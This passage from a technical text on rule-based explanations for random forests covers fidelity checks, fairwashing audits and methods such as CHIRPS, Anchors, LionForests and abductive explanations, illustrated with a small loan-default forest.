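With Δ at 10 percentage points, T at 90% and F at 5%, an honest explanation would show an unfairness of 8.5 points, 1.5 less than the model's. The alarm threshold has to be high enough to allow for this gap, but a high threshold also lets misleading explanations pass. In one experiment with a loose threshold, an explanation that looked perfectly fair passed the test. When the threshold was halved, the fairest-looking explanation that passed showed half of the model's unfairness. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual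 Explanations* (2026) concludes that no existing test can rule out fairwashing in general.

All these tests assume that the auditor sees the model's real predictions. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) consider a company that runs one model for the auditor and another for its customers. They prove that an auditor who can query only the company's own interface cannot detect this if the substitute model passes the fairness test. A second source that the company does not control can reveal the manipulation, even if that source is imperfect. In a trial on census data, the auditor sent 750 queries and cross-checked 127 of them, using names to guess people's gender. The auditor guessed correctly 94% of the time and detected the manipulation in 70% of cases. An auditor of the lender could use borrowers' decision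 letters as the second source.

### A checking procedure

These findings suggest a series of checks for any short rule set:

1. **Use fresh records.** Take records that played no part in growing the forest or choosing the rules, and run both models on them. Fidelity does not depend on outcomes, so the lender can include recent applications whose loans are still running. This matters for small data sets. If the two models agreed on 64 of 67 held-out loans, the true fidelity could plausibly be anywhere between 88% and 98%.
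2. **Compare with the empty description.** Report how often the rule set agrees with the forest overall and for each class, next to the score of always predicting the most common class.
3. **Check each rule.** Among the records a rule covers, count how often the forest predicts the rule's class. In an ordered list, count only the records that reach the rule. Whether the rule's stated probability matches the outcomes is a separate check.
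4. **Check each group.** Repeat the second step for each sex, age band, region or other group that matters, even if the rules never mention it.
5. **Compare the features.** Look for features that the rules use but few trees do, and for features that many trees use but the rules leave out. The second kind would have exposed the rule list that ranked gender last.
6. **Look at the default rule.** Count how many cases no other rule covers and measure fidelity among them. It can be much lower there than elsewhere, as it was for Forest-ORE.
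7. **Ask someone who knows the field** to read the rules and look for implausible ones.

The summary that consists of R1 alone has 95% fidelity overall and 100% inside R1, but R1 covers only 20 of the 200 loans. The default rule covers the other 180, including all ten on which the summary and the forest disagree. Adding the rule "D over 50 and I at most 35, predict default" raises fidelity to 100% in every group.

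How closely the rules must match the forest depends on their use. A developer who wants a rough picture of the forest may be satisfied with 90% agreement. If the lender quotes single rules in letters to applicants, each of those rules should match the forest almost always.

### Reviewing implausible rules

A rule set that copied a forest perfectly would also copy its flaws, so someone has to judge whether the rules make sense. A short rule set is not enough for this, because methods that select rules tend to drop the rare and odd ones. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *RuleExplorer*, give the example of a forest that approves credit card applications because the applicant has a driving licence. The forest learned this because past applicants with a licence usually also had good credit histories. The bank and trading experts who helped design their tool wanted to see such rules.

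RuleExplorer finds anomalous rules among tens of thousands by training a simple model to predict a rule's class from its conditions. The lower the probability the simple model gives to the class the rule actually predicts, the higher the rule's anomaly score. In a lender's forest, a rule that predicted default for borrowers with high incomes and low debt ratios would get a high score.

*Interactive Visual Exploration of Rule-Based Model Logic* (Andrienko, Andrienko and Kathirgamanathan, 2026) describes RuleSense, a visual tool that lets a reviewer filter a forest's rules by their conditions. Without any data, a reviewer can find all rules of a class that have no condition on a feature they ought to use. Andrienko and colleagues applied the tool to a forest of 100 trees that recognizes fishing boats' activities from their movements. The forest was right on 99.33% of test cases and contained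 9,939 different rules. Among the rules for entering or leaving a port, 144 had no condition on the distance to a port. Another 53 rules predicted that a boat was at anchor without setting an upper limit on its speed.

Removing either group did not reduce accuracy on the test data. One implausible rule has little influence when 100 trees vote, so finding a few does not prove that the forest's decisions are implausible. Their origin may still be worth investigating, since such rules can matter more for new cases unlike the test data.

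Four machine-learning experts and an epidemiologist commented on the method, mostly based on slides and conversations with its developers. The epidemiologist examined a forest that predicts Covid-19 levels in Spanish provinces with 91% accuracy. Its rules treated the level in each past week separately and did not capture whether cases were rising or falling, which suggested a specific improvement to the model. But the epidemiologist needed the developers' help to read the more advanced charts, so a specialist working alone might not have reached this conclusion.

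One of the machine-learning experts objected that RuleSense analyzes rules in isolation, although the forest combines them by voting. RuleSense flags a rule as potentially redundant if a more general rule predicts the same class. In the lender's forest, R1 lies entirely inside R2 and both predict default, so RuleSense would flag R1, but dropping it would change the forest's prediction for ten borrowers. Andrienko and colleagues therefore advise against removing any rule without checking the effect on representative test data.

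## Giving reasons for one prediction from the rules it matches

A summary such as R1 can leave applicant B without a reason, but the full forest cannot, because every case lands in one leaf of each tree. B, with a debt ratio of 55 and an income of 33, matches three rules:

| Tree | Matching rule | Vote | Past loans | Loans that defaulted | Lift for the rule's own class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
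| 1 | D over 40 and I over 30 | repay | 45 | 17 | 0.83 |
| 2 | D over 30 and I at most 35 (R2) | default | 60 | 36 | 2.4 |
| 3 | D over 50 (R3) | default | 30 | 19 | 2.53 |

In a forest of 500 trees, B would match 500 rules. A case rationale, the reason given for one prediction, has to reduce them to something a person can read. It can show one or several of the matching rules, or build a new rule from their conditions.

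### Picking the best matching rule

The simplest method discards the trees that voted for the losing class, ranks the remaining rules by a score and shows the top one. If the score is lift, the top rule for B is R3, so the explanation is that the forest predicts default because the debt ratio is over 50.

R3 is true of B and fully explains Tree 3's vote. But if B's income were 40 instead of 33, R3 would still hold, while Tree 2 would switch its vote to repayment and the forest would predict repayment by two votes to one. Income was therefore as decisive as debt, but B could not learn this from the rationale, which also omits Tree 1's vote for repayment.

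Shahid and Farooq (2025), in *Boosted Random Forests for Predicting Treatment Failure of Chemotherapy Regimens*, use a score that takes the size of the leaf into account. Their model predicts whether doctors will have to abandon a cancer patient's chemotherapy plan. It has five small forests of five trees each, and each new forest concentrates on the errors of the earlier ones. To explain a prediction, the method drops every forest that disagrees with the final answer, then every remaining tree that disagrees. It ranks the surviving rules by

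$$\text{rule score}=\text{class probability in the leaf}\times\text{number of training records in the leaf}.$$

Shahid and Farooq looked at 50 test patients, ten for each of five cancers. On average, 15 of the 25 trees matched the forest's prediction, and only about six rules per patient scored above 30. Of the three example rules they print, the strongest scores 140 and has nine conditions, on tumour size, an overall health score and the doses of several drugs. The weakest scores 11 and predicts failure for patients under 36 who received more than 1.8 grams of a certain class of drugs in the past six months. They did not test whether the top-ranked rules describe the model's decisions well, and they let the oncologists choose the cut-off for showing a rule.

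In the lender's forest, the score is the number of past loans in the leaf that had the predicted outcome. R2 scores 36, R3 19 and R1 16, so R2 would be given as the reason for both A and B. R2 includes a condition on income, but the forest predicts default for only half of the loans R2 covers. R1 matches the forest on every loan it covers, but comes last because it covers few past loans. The score protects against tiny leaves that look pure by luck, but it favours broad rules that the other trees often outvote.

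### Building a rule from the winning paths

The rule that best explains B's result, "D over 50 and I at most 35", combines conditions from Trees 2 and 3.

CHIRPS (Collection of High Importance Random Path Snippets) builds such combined rules for random forests in five steps:

1. It sends the case down every tree and keeps only the paths that voted for the winning class.
2. It groups similar thresholds into a few bins, so that near-identical conditions count as one.
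3. It looks for conditions, or combinations of conditions, that occur on many of these paths.
4. It ranks these snippets by a score that the user can set to reward frequency, length and how well a snippet separates the classes in the training records. Starting from an empty rule, it adds them one at a time, keeping a snippet only if the rule improves.
5. It removes conditions that turn out to make little difference.

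Precision in CHIRPS measures agreement with the forest, not with the records' true outcomes. Step 4 uses a stricter version, called stability, which penalizes small regions. A rule that covers only the case being explained has perfect precision but a stability of at most 33%.

For B, CHIRPS would start with the paths of Trees 2 and 3. The forest predicts default for 15% of all past loans, for 67% of those with D over 50, and for 100% of those with D over 50 and I at most 35. If the bins keep the thresholds 30 and 50 apart, CHIRPS returns this last rule. It also reports how much the precision falls when one condition is reversed. If I is over 35 instead, the forest predicts default for none of the ten matching loans. If D is at most 50 instead, it predicts default for 10 of 75, or 13%. Both conditions therefore matter, which R3 alone would not have shown.

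The main test of CHIRPS covered nine data sets, with forests of 200 to 1,600 trees. The developers explained held-out cases one at a time and measured each rule on the other held-out cases. Mean precision ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 across the data sets, and mean coverage from 0.04 to 0.54. Precision was at least as high as that of the rival methods, and coverage was much higher than that of Anchors, a method that searches for a rule by altering the inputs. On stability, CHIRPS ranked detectably above every rival on five data sets, while one rival ranked detectably above it on one. An explanation took between 0.3 and 47 seconds on average, depending on the data set. One weakness of the comparison is that Anchors needs binned features, so it explained a separate forest trained on binned data.

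*Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* describes a method that also starts from the trees that voted for the winning class. It drops a tree if another is at least as good on all four measures (support, precision, accuracy and rule length) and better on at least one. It then merges the conditions of the remaining paths, keeping the tightest threshold on each feature within a tree and the loosest across trees.

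For B, this second choice removes the benefit of combining. The selection keeps trees 2 and 3, since R2 has more support and R3 has more precision. The loosest debt threshold is "D over 30", so the merged rule is R2 again, whereas the tightest thresholds would have given "D over 50 and I at most 35". A borrower who meets the loosest condition may not meet the others, so the merged rule can cover many cases in which some of the winning trees would have voted differently.

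Across four data sets, measured precision was 66–82% for forests of ten trees and 39–79% for forests of 100 or 1,000. These results fit this pattern, since more trees bring more thresholds to loosen. These forests used splits chosen at random to protect the privacy of the training records, so the figures may not apply to ordinary forests.

LocalLSSFind, the method in *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (Vuk, Ihlo and Behr, 2026), drops the thresholds. It records only which features occur on a path and whether the case went to the high or the low side. It ignores splits that barely reduced impurity, and reports a combination if it is common both on the case's own paths and on paths throughout the forest. On B's paths, "high D" occurs in all three trees and "high D and low I" in only one.

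Vuk and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the method finds the combinations that really drive the outcome for that case. The proof assumes, among other things, that the true average outcome is a sum of threshold rules, so the result is about the process that produced the data. If a lender's forest has learned something false, the lender would need a different kind of explanation, because it has to justify what its forest did.

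### Showing a few rules with weights

A forest's prediction is an average over its trees, so it can be explained by a weighted average of a few rules. *BELLATREX* (Dedja, Nakano and colleagues, 2022) shows one to three rules that the case matches, each with a weight. It keeps the 20, 50 or 80 trees whose predictions for the case are closest to the forest's. It describes the case's path through each tree by how often the path tests each feature, with tests near the root counting more. It then clusters similar paths and shows the path nearest the centre of each cluster. A rule's weight is the share of the kept trees in its cluster.

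In one Bellatrex example, a forest predicted house values in Boston, scaled from 0 to 1. For one neighbourhood it predicted 0.633. Bellatrex showed two rules with weights of 0.90 and 0.10, which predicted 0.625 and 0.628. The main rule relied mostly on a high number of rooms. The other also used the share of poorer residents and the number of pupils per teacher. The weights show which of these two routes to the prediction is more common.

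Dedja and colleagues tested the method on 89 data sets, with forests of 100 trees. On the 24 two-class data sets, they measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| | Mean AUROC | Mean conditions shown per case |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.855 | – |
| Bellatrex | 0.847 | 8.6 |
| SIRUS | 0.816 | 11.8 |
| Single decision tree | 0.778 | 4.4 |

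Bellatrex showed 1.7 rules per case on average and lost little accuracy. For each case, it tries up to 27 settings and keeps the one whose prediction is closest to the forest's. Among 100 trees, some path will usually have a leaf value near the average, whatever its conditions are, so a close match doesn't show that the chosen conditions were the important ones.

The selection also tends to remove dissenting votes. Under soft voting, B's three leaves have default probabilities of 0.38, 0.60 and 0.63, and the forest's average is 0.54. If Bellatrex kept the two trees closest to that average, it would drop Tree 1. If it kept all three and formed two clusters, it would group Trees 1 and 2, because both test D and then I. Bellatrex describes a path without its thresholds or the direction taken at each split, so a single rule would represent two opposite votes.

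### Looking up rules mined in advance

All these methods build a new explanation for each case. Boström and colleagues instead mine one collection of rules and look up those that apply. In the version that follows the forest's decisions most closely, they take each training record, collect the conditions on the paths it follows in the trees that agreed with the forest, and attach the forest's predicted class. Association-rule mining then finds conditions that occur together in several records and nearly always go with the same class. For a new case, the user sees the mined rules whose conditions all lie on the case's paths and whose class matches the forest's prediction.

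The lookup can fail because no rule applies or because a rule applies that predicts the other class. Boström and colleagues measured both failures on eight data sets, with forests of 100 trees, and averaged the results over several settings.

| What each mined item set represents | Cases with no applicable rule | Cases with at least one contradicting rule |
|---|---|---|
| One leaf | 27% | 11% |
| One tree's prediction for one record | 22% | 18% |
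| One record, all trees | 34% | 7% |
| One record, agreeing trees only | 34% | 5% |

The versions with one item set per record contradicted the forest least but left a third of the cases unexplained. They took about five seconds in total, compared with 84 seconds for the version based on leaves and 221 for the one based on single predictions.

A rule that contradicts the forest's prediction can still be correct. On finished tic-tac-toe boards, a forest with more than 9,000 leaves was sometimes wrong about who had won. The mined rules included the eight ways for a player to get three in a row, and occasionally they were right where the forest was wrong. In those cases, the rule would be a false explanation of the forest's prediction even though it describes the game correctly.

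### Searching for a rule without opening the forest

Anchors treats the model as a black box, so it works on a forest, a neural network or anything else that predicts classes. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor as a rule that is true of the case and under which the model almost always gives the same prediction as it gave for the case:

$$\text{prec}(A)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\cdot\mid A)}\big[\mathbf{1}[f(z)=f(x)]\big]\ \ge\ \tau$$

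Here x is the case, f is the model, and z is an altered version of the case that still satisfies the rule A. The threshold τ is usually 0.95. The program can only estimate the precision by sampling, so it requires the condition to hold with high confidence. Among the rules that pass, it looks for the rule with the most coverage, the share of all sampled cases to which a rule applies.

The Anchors search starts from the empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten best candidates in each round. It draws more samples only for the candidates that are hardest to tell apart, which avoids many calls to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues report running times from a few seconds to a few minutes. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing rules found for earlier cases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) discusses Anchors alongside LIME, which alters the inputs in a closely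 related way but gives each feature a weight instead of producing a rule.

In their main test on tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues used three data sets (income, reoffending and online loans) and three models, including an ensemble of 400 boosted trees. They found rules for some cases and applied them to others. Average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, and average coverage from 1.1% to 28.6%. When they applied LIME's weights to new cases without restriction, precision was only 66–81%. A typical loan rule for the boosted trees was "if the credit score is at most 649, predict a bad loan".

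A rule's precision in Anchors depends on how the method alters the inputs. For tables, it fixes the features in the rule and takes the remaining values from a randomly chosen record. If it fixes D over 50 for B and draws the income from any past loan, the forest predicts default whenever that income is at most 35. This is true of 95 of the 200 loans, so the rule "D over 50" would have a precision of 47.5%. The precision is higher, 67%, among the loans that really had D over 50, because high debt and low income often go together. Both figures are below 95%, so the search would continue and add income to the rule.

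Anchors would then have to express income as a band. If it used the bands in the loan table, it would return "D over 50 and I between 30 and 35", which has perfect precision but covers only ten loans. The rule leaves out borrowers with incomes below 30, although the forest predicts default for them too.

Predictions near a boundary produce the longest anchors. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a man whom a model placed in the high-income group with a probability of 0.57. His anchor needed nine conditions, including his age band, race, occupation and country, because almost any change would have altered the prediction. Two anchors with opposite predictions can also apply to the same case, since each allows some exceptions.

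In *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, Amoukou and Brunel (2021) found that Anchors was also unstable. On three data sets, it produced about 10, 7 and 14 different rules for slightly altered copies of one case, while their own method produced between 1.1 and 1.5. Their method first looks for the smallest set of features whose values keep the prediction the same with high probability. It then widens those values into the largest box where this still holds at every point. It uses a random forest to estimate the probabilities from real records, following both branches whenever a tree tests a feature outside the set.

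Requiring the rule to hold at every point is stricter than the requirement in Anchors, where the rule must hold only on average. Suppose the lender accepted a precision of 70%. Among past loans, "D over 40 and I at most 35" would pass, because the forest predicts default for 30 of the 40 it covers. But the forest always predicts repayment in one corner of the box, where D is between 40 and 50 and I is between 30 and 35, so a borrower there would receive a rule that is wrong for them.

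### What B's rationale should contain

Any of these methods can produce a rule that is true of B. A reader also needs to know how close the decision was, how well the rule matches the forest and where it came from. For B, a full rationale would look like this:

| Item | Applicant B |
|---|---|
| Prediction and votes | default, by two trees to one |
| Rule | D over 50 and I at most 35 |
| Origin | assembled from R2 and R3; not a leaf of any tree |
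| Support | 20 of 200 past loans (10%) |
| Agreement with the forest | the forest predicts default for all 20 |
| Precision | 17 of the 20 defaulted (85%) |
| Dissenting rule | Tree 1: D over 40 and I over 30, repay; 28 of 45 such loans were repaid |

Reporting the vote margin with a rule helps readers recognize a doubtful decision even when the rule is clear. In a 500-tree forest, a prediction that wins by 260 votes to 240 can come with a rule as short and precise as one that wins by 490 to 10. CHIRPS gave an example from a forest that predicted reoffending among people released from prison in North Carolina. The only condition in one person's rationale was that the person was not white. The vote was almost tied and the condition was a poor predictor, which showed that the prediction was little better than a guess. The rationale also showed a possible bias in the data. Under soft voting,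 the average probability should be reported in place of the vote margin.

CHIRPS drops the losing trees at the start as noise, but an applicant would often want to contest the votes that nearly changed the outcome. Tree 1's dissenting vote is weak evidence. Borrowers in its leaf repaid 62% of the time, less than the 75% for all borrowers, and the leaf voted for repayment only because more than half repaid. A reader can see this only if the rationale includes the dissenting rule and its counts. With 240 dissenting trees, the lender could mine their shared conditions as it would the winning trees' and show the most common ones.

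An explanation should list agreement with the forest and precision on separate lines, because "precision" can mean either one in these methods. Only the precision, 85%, describes what borrowers did, and it is probably too high, like other figures from the training loans. Both figures are based on just 20 loans, so the explanation should show the support beside them.

How to check a rule depends on where it came from. Anyone with the trained trees can find R3 in Tree 3 and confirm that it cast a vote. An assembled rule doesn't correspond to a single leaf, so its figures must come from a new count. For B, no exceptions are possible, because Trees 2 and 3 both vote for default throughout the box. In a large forest, where the conditions come from hundreds of paths, perfect agreement on past loans doesn't guarantee that a new loan in the box will get the same prediction. LionForests, which its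 developers have compared with CHIRPS and Anchors, instead builds rules that allow no exceptions.

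## Finding regions in which the prediction cannot change

*Conclusive Local Interpretation Rules for Random Forests* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2021) describes LionForests, a method that takes a single case and finds a box around it within which the forest's predicted class provably never changes. The guarantee covers unseen inputs in the box too, and the proof works by counting the trees' votes.

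### Holding a majority of the votes in place

A case can change without affecting a tree's vote as long as it stays in the same leaf's box. With two classes and hard voting, LionForests therefore only has to hold a majority of the trees in place:

1. It sends the case down every tree and keeps the trees that voted for the predicted class.
2. From these, it picks just over half of the forest's total number of trees.
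3. It takes the overlap of their leaf boxes and writes it as a rule.

Suppose 89 of 100 trees voted for default. Where the boxes of 51 of those trees overlap, all 51 still vote for default, so the other 49 can't change the prediction.

The lender's forest has three trees, so two are enough. Applicant A, with a debt ratio of 55 and an income of 25, has all three votes for default, which gives three possible pairs:

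| Trees | Overlap of their boxes | Past loans | Default votes inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | D over 40 and I at most 30 | 20 | 2 or 3 |
| 2 and 3 | D over 50 and I at most 35 | 20 | 2 or 3 |
| 1 and 3 | D over 50 and I at most 30 | 10 | 3 |

The forest predicts default everywhere in each box. The third box lies inside both of the others, so it is the least useful rule. For applicant B, only Trees 2 and 3 voted for default, so the second box is the only choice.

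Using more trees than necessary makes the box smaller. In a forest of 50 trees that detects forged banknotes, 39 trees voted for the predicted class on one note, and 38 of them tested the skewness of its image. On a scale from −1 to 1, the 38 conditions allowed only values from 0.21 to 0.29. Without the ten narrowest conditions, the range was 0.15 to 0.40. A majority of 50 is 26, so LionForests can drop 13 of the 39 trees. To decide which, it looks for a small set of features such that enough paths test no others, groups similar paths, and then drops any surplus paths at random.

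The rule guarantees the predicted class but not the vote margin. If 490 of 500 trees voted for default and LionForests kept 251, the rule could also cover borrowers for whom only 251 trees vote for default. A lender who wanted to guarantee at least 80% of the votes would have to use the overlap of 400 trees' boxes, which would give a narrower rule.

Under soft voting, a majority of trees doesn't fix the average probability, so Mollas and colleagues add a requirement on that average. A safe way to check it is to give every omitted tree the lowest default probability among its leaves. For A, Trees 1 and 2 pass, since (0.80 + 0.60 + 0.18)/3 is 0.53. Trees 2 and 3 fail, since (0.60 + 0.63 + 0.13)/3 is only 0.45. Yet the prediction can't change in their box either. D is over 50 there, so Tree 1 can't reach its leaf with 0.13, and the true minimum of the average is 0.54. The quick check can therefore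 reject a region that a full search would accept.

With three or more classes, the winning class may have less than half the votes. Mollas and colleagues give an example with 45, 35 and 20 votes from 100 trees. LionForests then keeps all 80 paths of the two leading classes and 11 of the third class. If the nine omitted trees all switched to the second class, it would have 44 votes and still lose. The argument is correct, but the 45 winning paths and 11 from each rival would be enough. Even if the other 33 trees all voted for one rival, it would have only 44 votes.

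For forests that predict numbers, LionForests gives a rule with a margin of error. It assigns each omitted tree the leaf value farthest from its current prediction and calculates how much the average would move. As published, this calculation can understate the error because changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose two omitted trees both predict 20, and one can range from 18 to 30 and the other from 10 to 22. The calculation adds 10 for the first and subtracts 10 for the second, so the total change is zero, but both trees could rise, by a total of 12. The margin is therefore an estimate, unlike the guarantee for forests that predict classes.

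### Longer rules that cover fewer cases

Mollas and colleagues compared LionForests with other methods on eight data sets. The table shows averages:

| Method | Conditions per rule | Share of records covered |
|---|---|---|
| LionForests | 7.66 | 1.26% |
| Anchors | 3.49 | 14.8% |
| CHIRPS | 2.53 | 29.5% |

Anchors and CHIRPS can't explain numerical predictions, so their averages may come from fewer data sets. Even so, the guarantee clearly makes rules longer and narrower. A typical LionForests rule has two to three times as many conditions as those from the other methods and applies to about one record in 80.

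In the classification tests, LionForests rules had a precision of 100% on all but two data sets, where they covered no other records. The study reports a precision of 55% for CHIRPS and 43% for Anchors, far below the over 90% that the developers of those methods measured, and does not explain the difference. It sampled at most 100 records per data set, so these precision figures are weak evidence.

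The banknote data show how the other rules fail. The forest called one note a forgery, and three methods gave these reasons, with all features scaled to run from −1 to 1:

- LionForests: variance at least 0.36 and kurtosis at least −0.62.
- CHIRPS: variance over 0.23.
- Anchors: variance over 0.42.

When Mollas and colleagues changed only the note's kurtosis, to −1, the forest classified it as genuine. The CHIRPS and Anchors rules still applied, so both were wrong about the changed note. Mollas and colleagues found similar counterexamples for defragTrees, which summarizes a whole forest, and for single trees that imitate the forest. Anchors allows some exceptions by design, so one counterexample doesn't contradict its claim, but it does show that a reader can't treat such a rule as a guarantee.

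The guarantee also made some LionForests rules extremely narrow. For a second note, the rule required a kurtosis between −0.92 and −0.89, a range that covers 1.5% of the scale.

LionForests also has a weakness with categorical features. In an example from census data, it shortened a rule from 11 conditions to four, and the short rule omits the person's native country. But two values of that feature, one of them Mexico, might change the prediction. The program lists these values in a separate display, so someone who read only the rule would believe that the country never matters.

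### Conditions that do no work

Some of the extra length is avoidable. Applicant C has a debt ratio of 55 and an income of 60, and the forest predicts repayment by two votes to one. The leaf boxes of Trees 1 and 2 overlap in "D over 40 and I over 35", which covers 25 past loans. But the forest predicts repayment for everyone with an income over 35, which covers 105 past loans, so the condition on D is unnecessary.

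Tree 1 tests D first, so every path through it includes a condition on D, including the path for "D over 40 and I over 30". An income over 30 leads to repayment whatever the result of that test.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) showed in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* that such needless conditions are common and sometimes unavoidable. Suppose a lender refuses an application if at least one of ten warning signs is present. A tree that follows this policy must check the signs one after another. If only the last sign is present, the path has ten conditions, nine for absent signs and one for the present sign, although the present sign alone is enough for a refusal. Every order of tests produces such a path, so even the smallest correct tree contains one.

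Paths also contain needless conditions in trees that specialized programs have made as small as possible so that people can read them. In one such tree, two of a path's five conditions were enough to determine the prediction. Across the published trees of this kind that the study examined, between 55% and 75% of the paths had at least one needless condition.

In a single tree, needless conditions are easy to remove. The program drops the conditions on the path one at a time, and restores a condition only if a walk through the tree shows that a leaf with another class can now be reached. The number of steps grows at most in proportion to the size of the tree times the number of features. For C, this shortens Tree 1's rule to "I over 30" and Tree 2's to "I over 35", and their overlap is "I over 35". LionForests could shorten each path in this way before overlapping the boxes.

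This would still miss some guaranteed regions. In a large forest, one group of trees can form the majority for a class in one part of a box, and a different group can form it in another part. The predicted class then stays the same throughout the box, even though no fixed majority of trees does. Finding such regions requires analyzing all the trees together.

### Abductive explanations

An abductive explanation is a set of the case's feature values that fixes the forest's prediction whatever the other features are, and from which no feature can be dropped. For a case v with predicted class c, a set of features S fixes the prediction if

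$$\forall x:\ \Big[\bigwedge_{i\in S} x_i=v_i\Big]\ \rightarrow\ f(x)=c.$$

In words, every input x that has the same values as v on the features in S gets the same class as v. For C, the set contains only income, since an income of 60 guarantees a prediction of repayment at any debt ratio. For A, it contains both features, because a borrower with A's debt ratio of 55 is predicted to repay if their income is 60, and a borrower with A's income of 25 is predicted to repay if their debt ratio is 20.

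To compute an explanation, a program starts with all features and tries to drop them one at a time. Each time, it uses a logic solver to check whether any input matches the case on the remaining features but gets another class. The solver takes a list of yes-or-no variables and conditions on them, and either finds values that satisfy every condition or proves that there are none.

For the lender's forest, each variable stands for one of the five thresholds, for example "D is over 40". Some conditions, such as "if D is over 50, then D is over 40", keep the variables consistent. Others connect the thresholds to the leaves, so that R1 holds exactly when D is over 40 and I is at most 30. A last condition requires at least two trees to vote for the other class. If the solver finds a solution, that solution is a counterexample and the dropped feature has to go back in. If it proves that no solution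 exists, the feature was unnecessary.

For soft voting and boosting, the solver instead looks for the input that gives a rival class its largest possible lead. *Using MaxSAT for Efficient Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, by Ignatiev, Izza and colleagues, gives an example with six boosted trees that identify three species of iris. One flower has a petal length of 1.4, which alone fixes the score for setosa at 0.72. Whatever the flower's other measurements, versicolor can score at most 0.64 and virginica at most −0.42, so the petal length is a complete explanation of the prediction.

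The same kind of search finds contrastive explanations, which show why the forest did not predict the other class. Each is a smallest set of features whose values would have to change for the prediction to change. Applicant A has two such sets, one containing only the debt ratio and the other only income. The forest would predict repayment if A's debt ratio were at most 40, or if A's income were over 35.

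### Widening values to intervals

An abductive explanation for A guarantees a prediction of default for anyone with a debt ratio of exactly 55 and an income of exactly 25, but it doesn't cover a borrower with a debt ratio of 54. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) therefore widen each value to an interval, or to a set of values for a categorical feature, for as long as the guarantee holds. They call the result an inflated explanation. In a forest, it is enough to widen an interval from one threshold to the next.

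The program widens one feature at a time, and the order affects the result. If it starts with A's debt ratio and holds the income at 25, it can lower the limit on the debt ratio to 40. It can then raise the limit on income only to 30, because the forest predicts repayment for a borrower with a debt ratio of 45 and an income of 33. The result is "D over 40 and I at most 30". If it starts with the income, it can raise that limit to 35, but the debt ratio then has to stay over 50. These are the two larger boxes that LionForests found by pairing trees. For C, the program widens the income to "over 35", and the rule has no condition on the debt ratio.

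Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues choose the largest such box in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles* (IJCAI 2025). Their method alternates between two solvers. The first proposes the largest box around the case that avoids all the counterexamples found so far. The second searches that box for an input with a different predicted class. If it finds one, that input becomes a new counterexample and the first solver proposes another box. The first box without a counterexample is the most general explanation, because the method has already ruled out every larger box.

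The size of a box is the product of its widths, each written as a share of the feature's full range or of the training records. By the second measure, "D over 40 and I at most 30" has a size of 32.5% × 25%, or 8.1%. The method can reach it for A after eight larger boxes have failed, starting with the whole input space and ending with "D over 30 and I at most 30". That last box fails because it contains a borrower with a debt ratio of 35 for whom the forest predicts repayment. The other candidate, "D over 50 and I at most 35", has a size of 7.1%. Each box actually holds 20 loans, or 10%. Both sizes are too low because multiplying the shares treats debt and income as unrelated.

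Measuring by range is even more fragile. Suppose incomes start at 0. The box "D over 40 and I at most 30" is larger if the highest debt ratio in the training data is below 110, and the other box is larger if it is above 110. One unusual borrower could therefore change which reason A gets.

Izza and colleagues tested the method on 12 data sets with numerical features, using 25 cases from each. On half of the data sets, the most general explanations covered on average at least twice as much of the input space as the ordinary inflated ones. On the appendicitis data, for example, average coverage rose from 5.3% to 18.4%. The number of features in the explanations barely changed on most data sets. The coverage percentages are shares of the space of possible inputs, so they are not comparable with the 1.26% of records that LionForests rules covered.

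### How hard the search is

For a single tree, the time needed to find an explanation grows only moderately with the size of the tree. For a random forest, checking a proposed explanation can itself be hard. In 2021, Izza and Marques-Silva proved that deciding whether a set of features is an abductive explanation of a random forest is complete for a complexity class called D^P. The set must fix the prediction, which one counterexample can disprove, and it must contain no unnecessary feature, which takes one counterexample per feature to prove. Problems in D^P combine one question of each kind. Checking a counterexample is quick, but finding one, or showing that there is none, can require searching a huge number of combinations, and no known method solves the hardest problems in D^P quickly in every case. The search for the most general explanation can also take a number of rounds that grows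 exponentially with the number of features and thresholds.

The theory describes the worst case, and the forests in the experiments were much easier:

| Task | Model | Time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated explanation | forests of 100 trees, hard voting, 38 data sets | 7 seconds on average, 144 on the slowest data set |
| Most general explanation | forests with hard voting, 12 data sets | 33 seconds on average, 196 on the slowest data set |
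| Abductive explanation | forests with soft voting | under 2 seconds on most data sets, 28 on the slowest |
| Abductive explanation | boosted trees, 21 data sets | 3 seconds on average, 42 at most |

*Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) reports the figures for soft voting and describes how to write such a forest for the solver. For the most general explanations, a commercial optimizer finished all 300 cases, while a free solver given an equivalent version of the problem exceeded the limit of 15 minutes per case on 34 of them. On the boosted trees, the provably correct explanations were faster to compute than the sampled ones from Anchors, which took 10 seconds per case on average.

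The trees in all these forests were shallow, usually three to six tests deep and never more than ten. Forests with unpruned trees have many more leaves, and these experiments don't show how the solvers would perform on them.

The length of the explanations is a more serious problem than the time. On a German credit data set with 21 features, the inflated explanations used 12.3 features on average. A list of 12 conditions may be an exact reason for refusing credit, but few applicants could use it. On sonar measurements with 60 features, the explanations used 35.9. They were short on other data sets, averaging only 2.2 of the nine features in data from a lending platform.

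### Inputs that cannot occur

Explanations can be long partly because the guarantee covers every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. Suppose a forest uses a borrower's age and the number of years in their current job. A solver may find that the prediction would change for a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. It then has to add a condition to exclude this case, although no such applicant exists.

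The banknote test has the same weakness. A kurtosis of −1 is the lowest in the data, but nobody showed that a real note could combine it with the other three measurements. If no note can, the shorter CHIRPS and Anchors rules may be correct for every note the forest will classify.

The usual reply is to tell the solver which inputs are possible. With a set of constraints K, the requirement becomes

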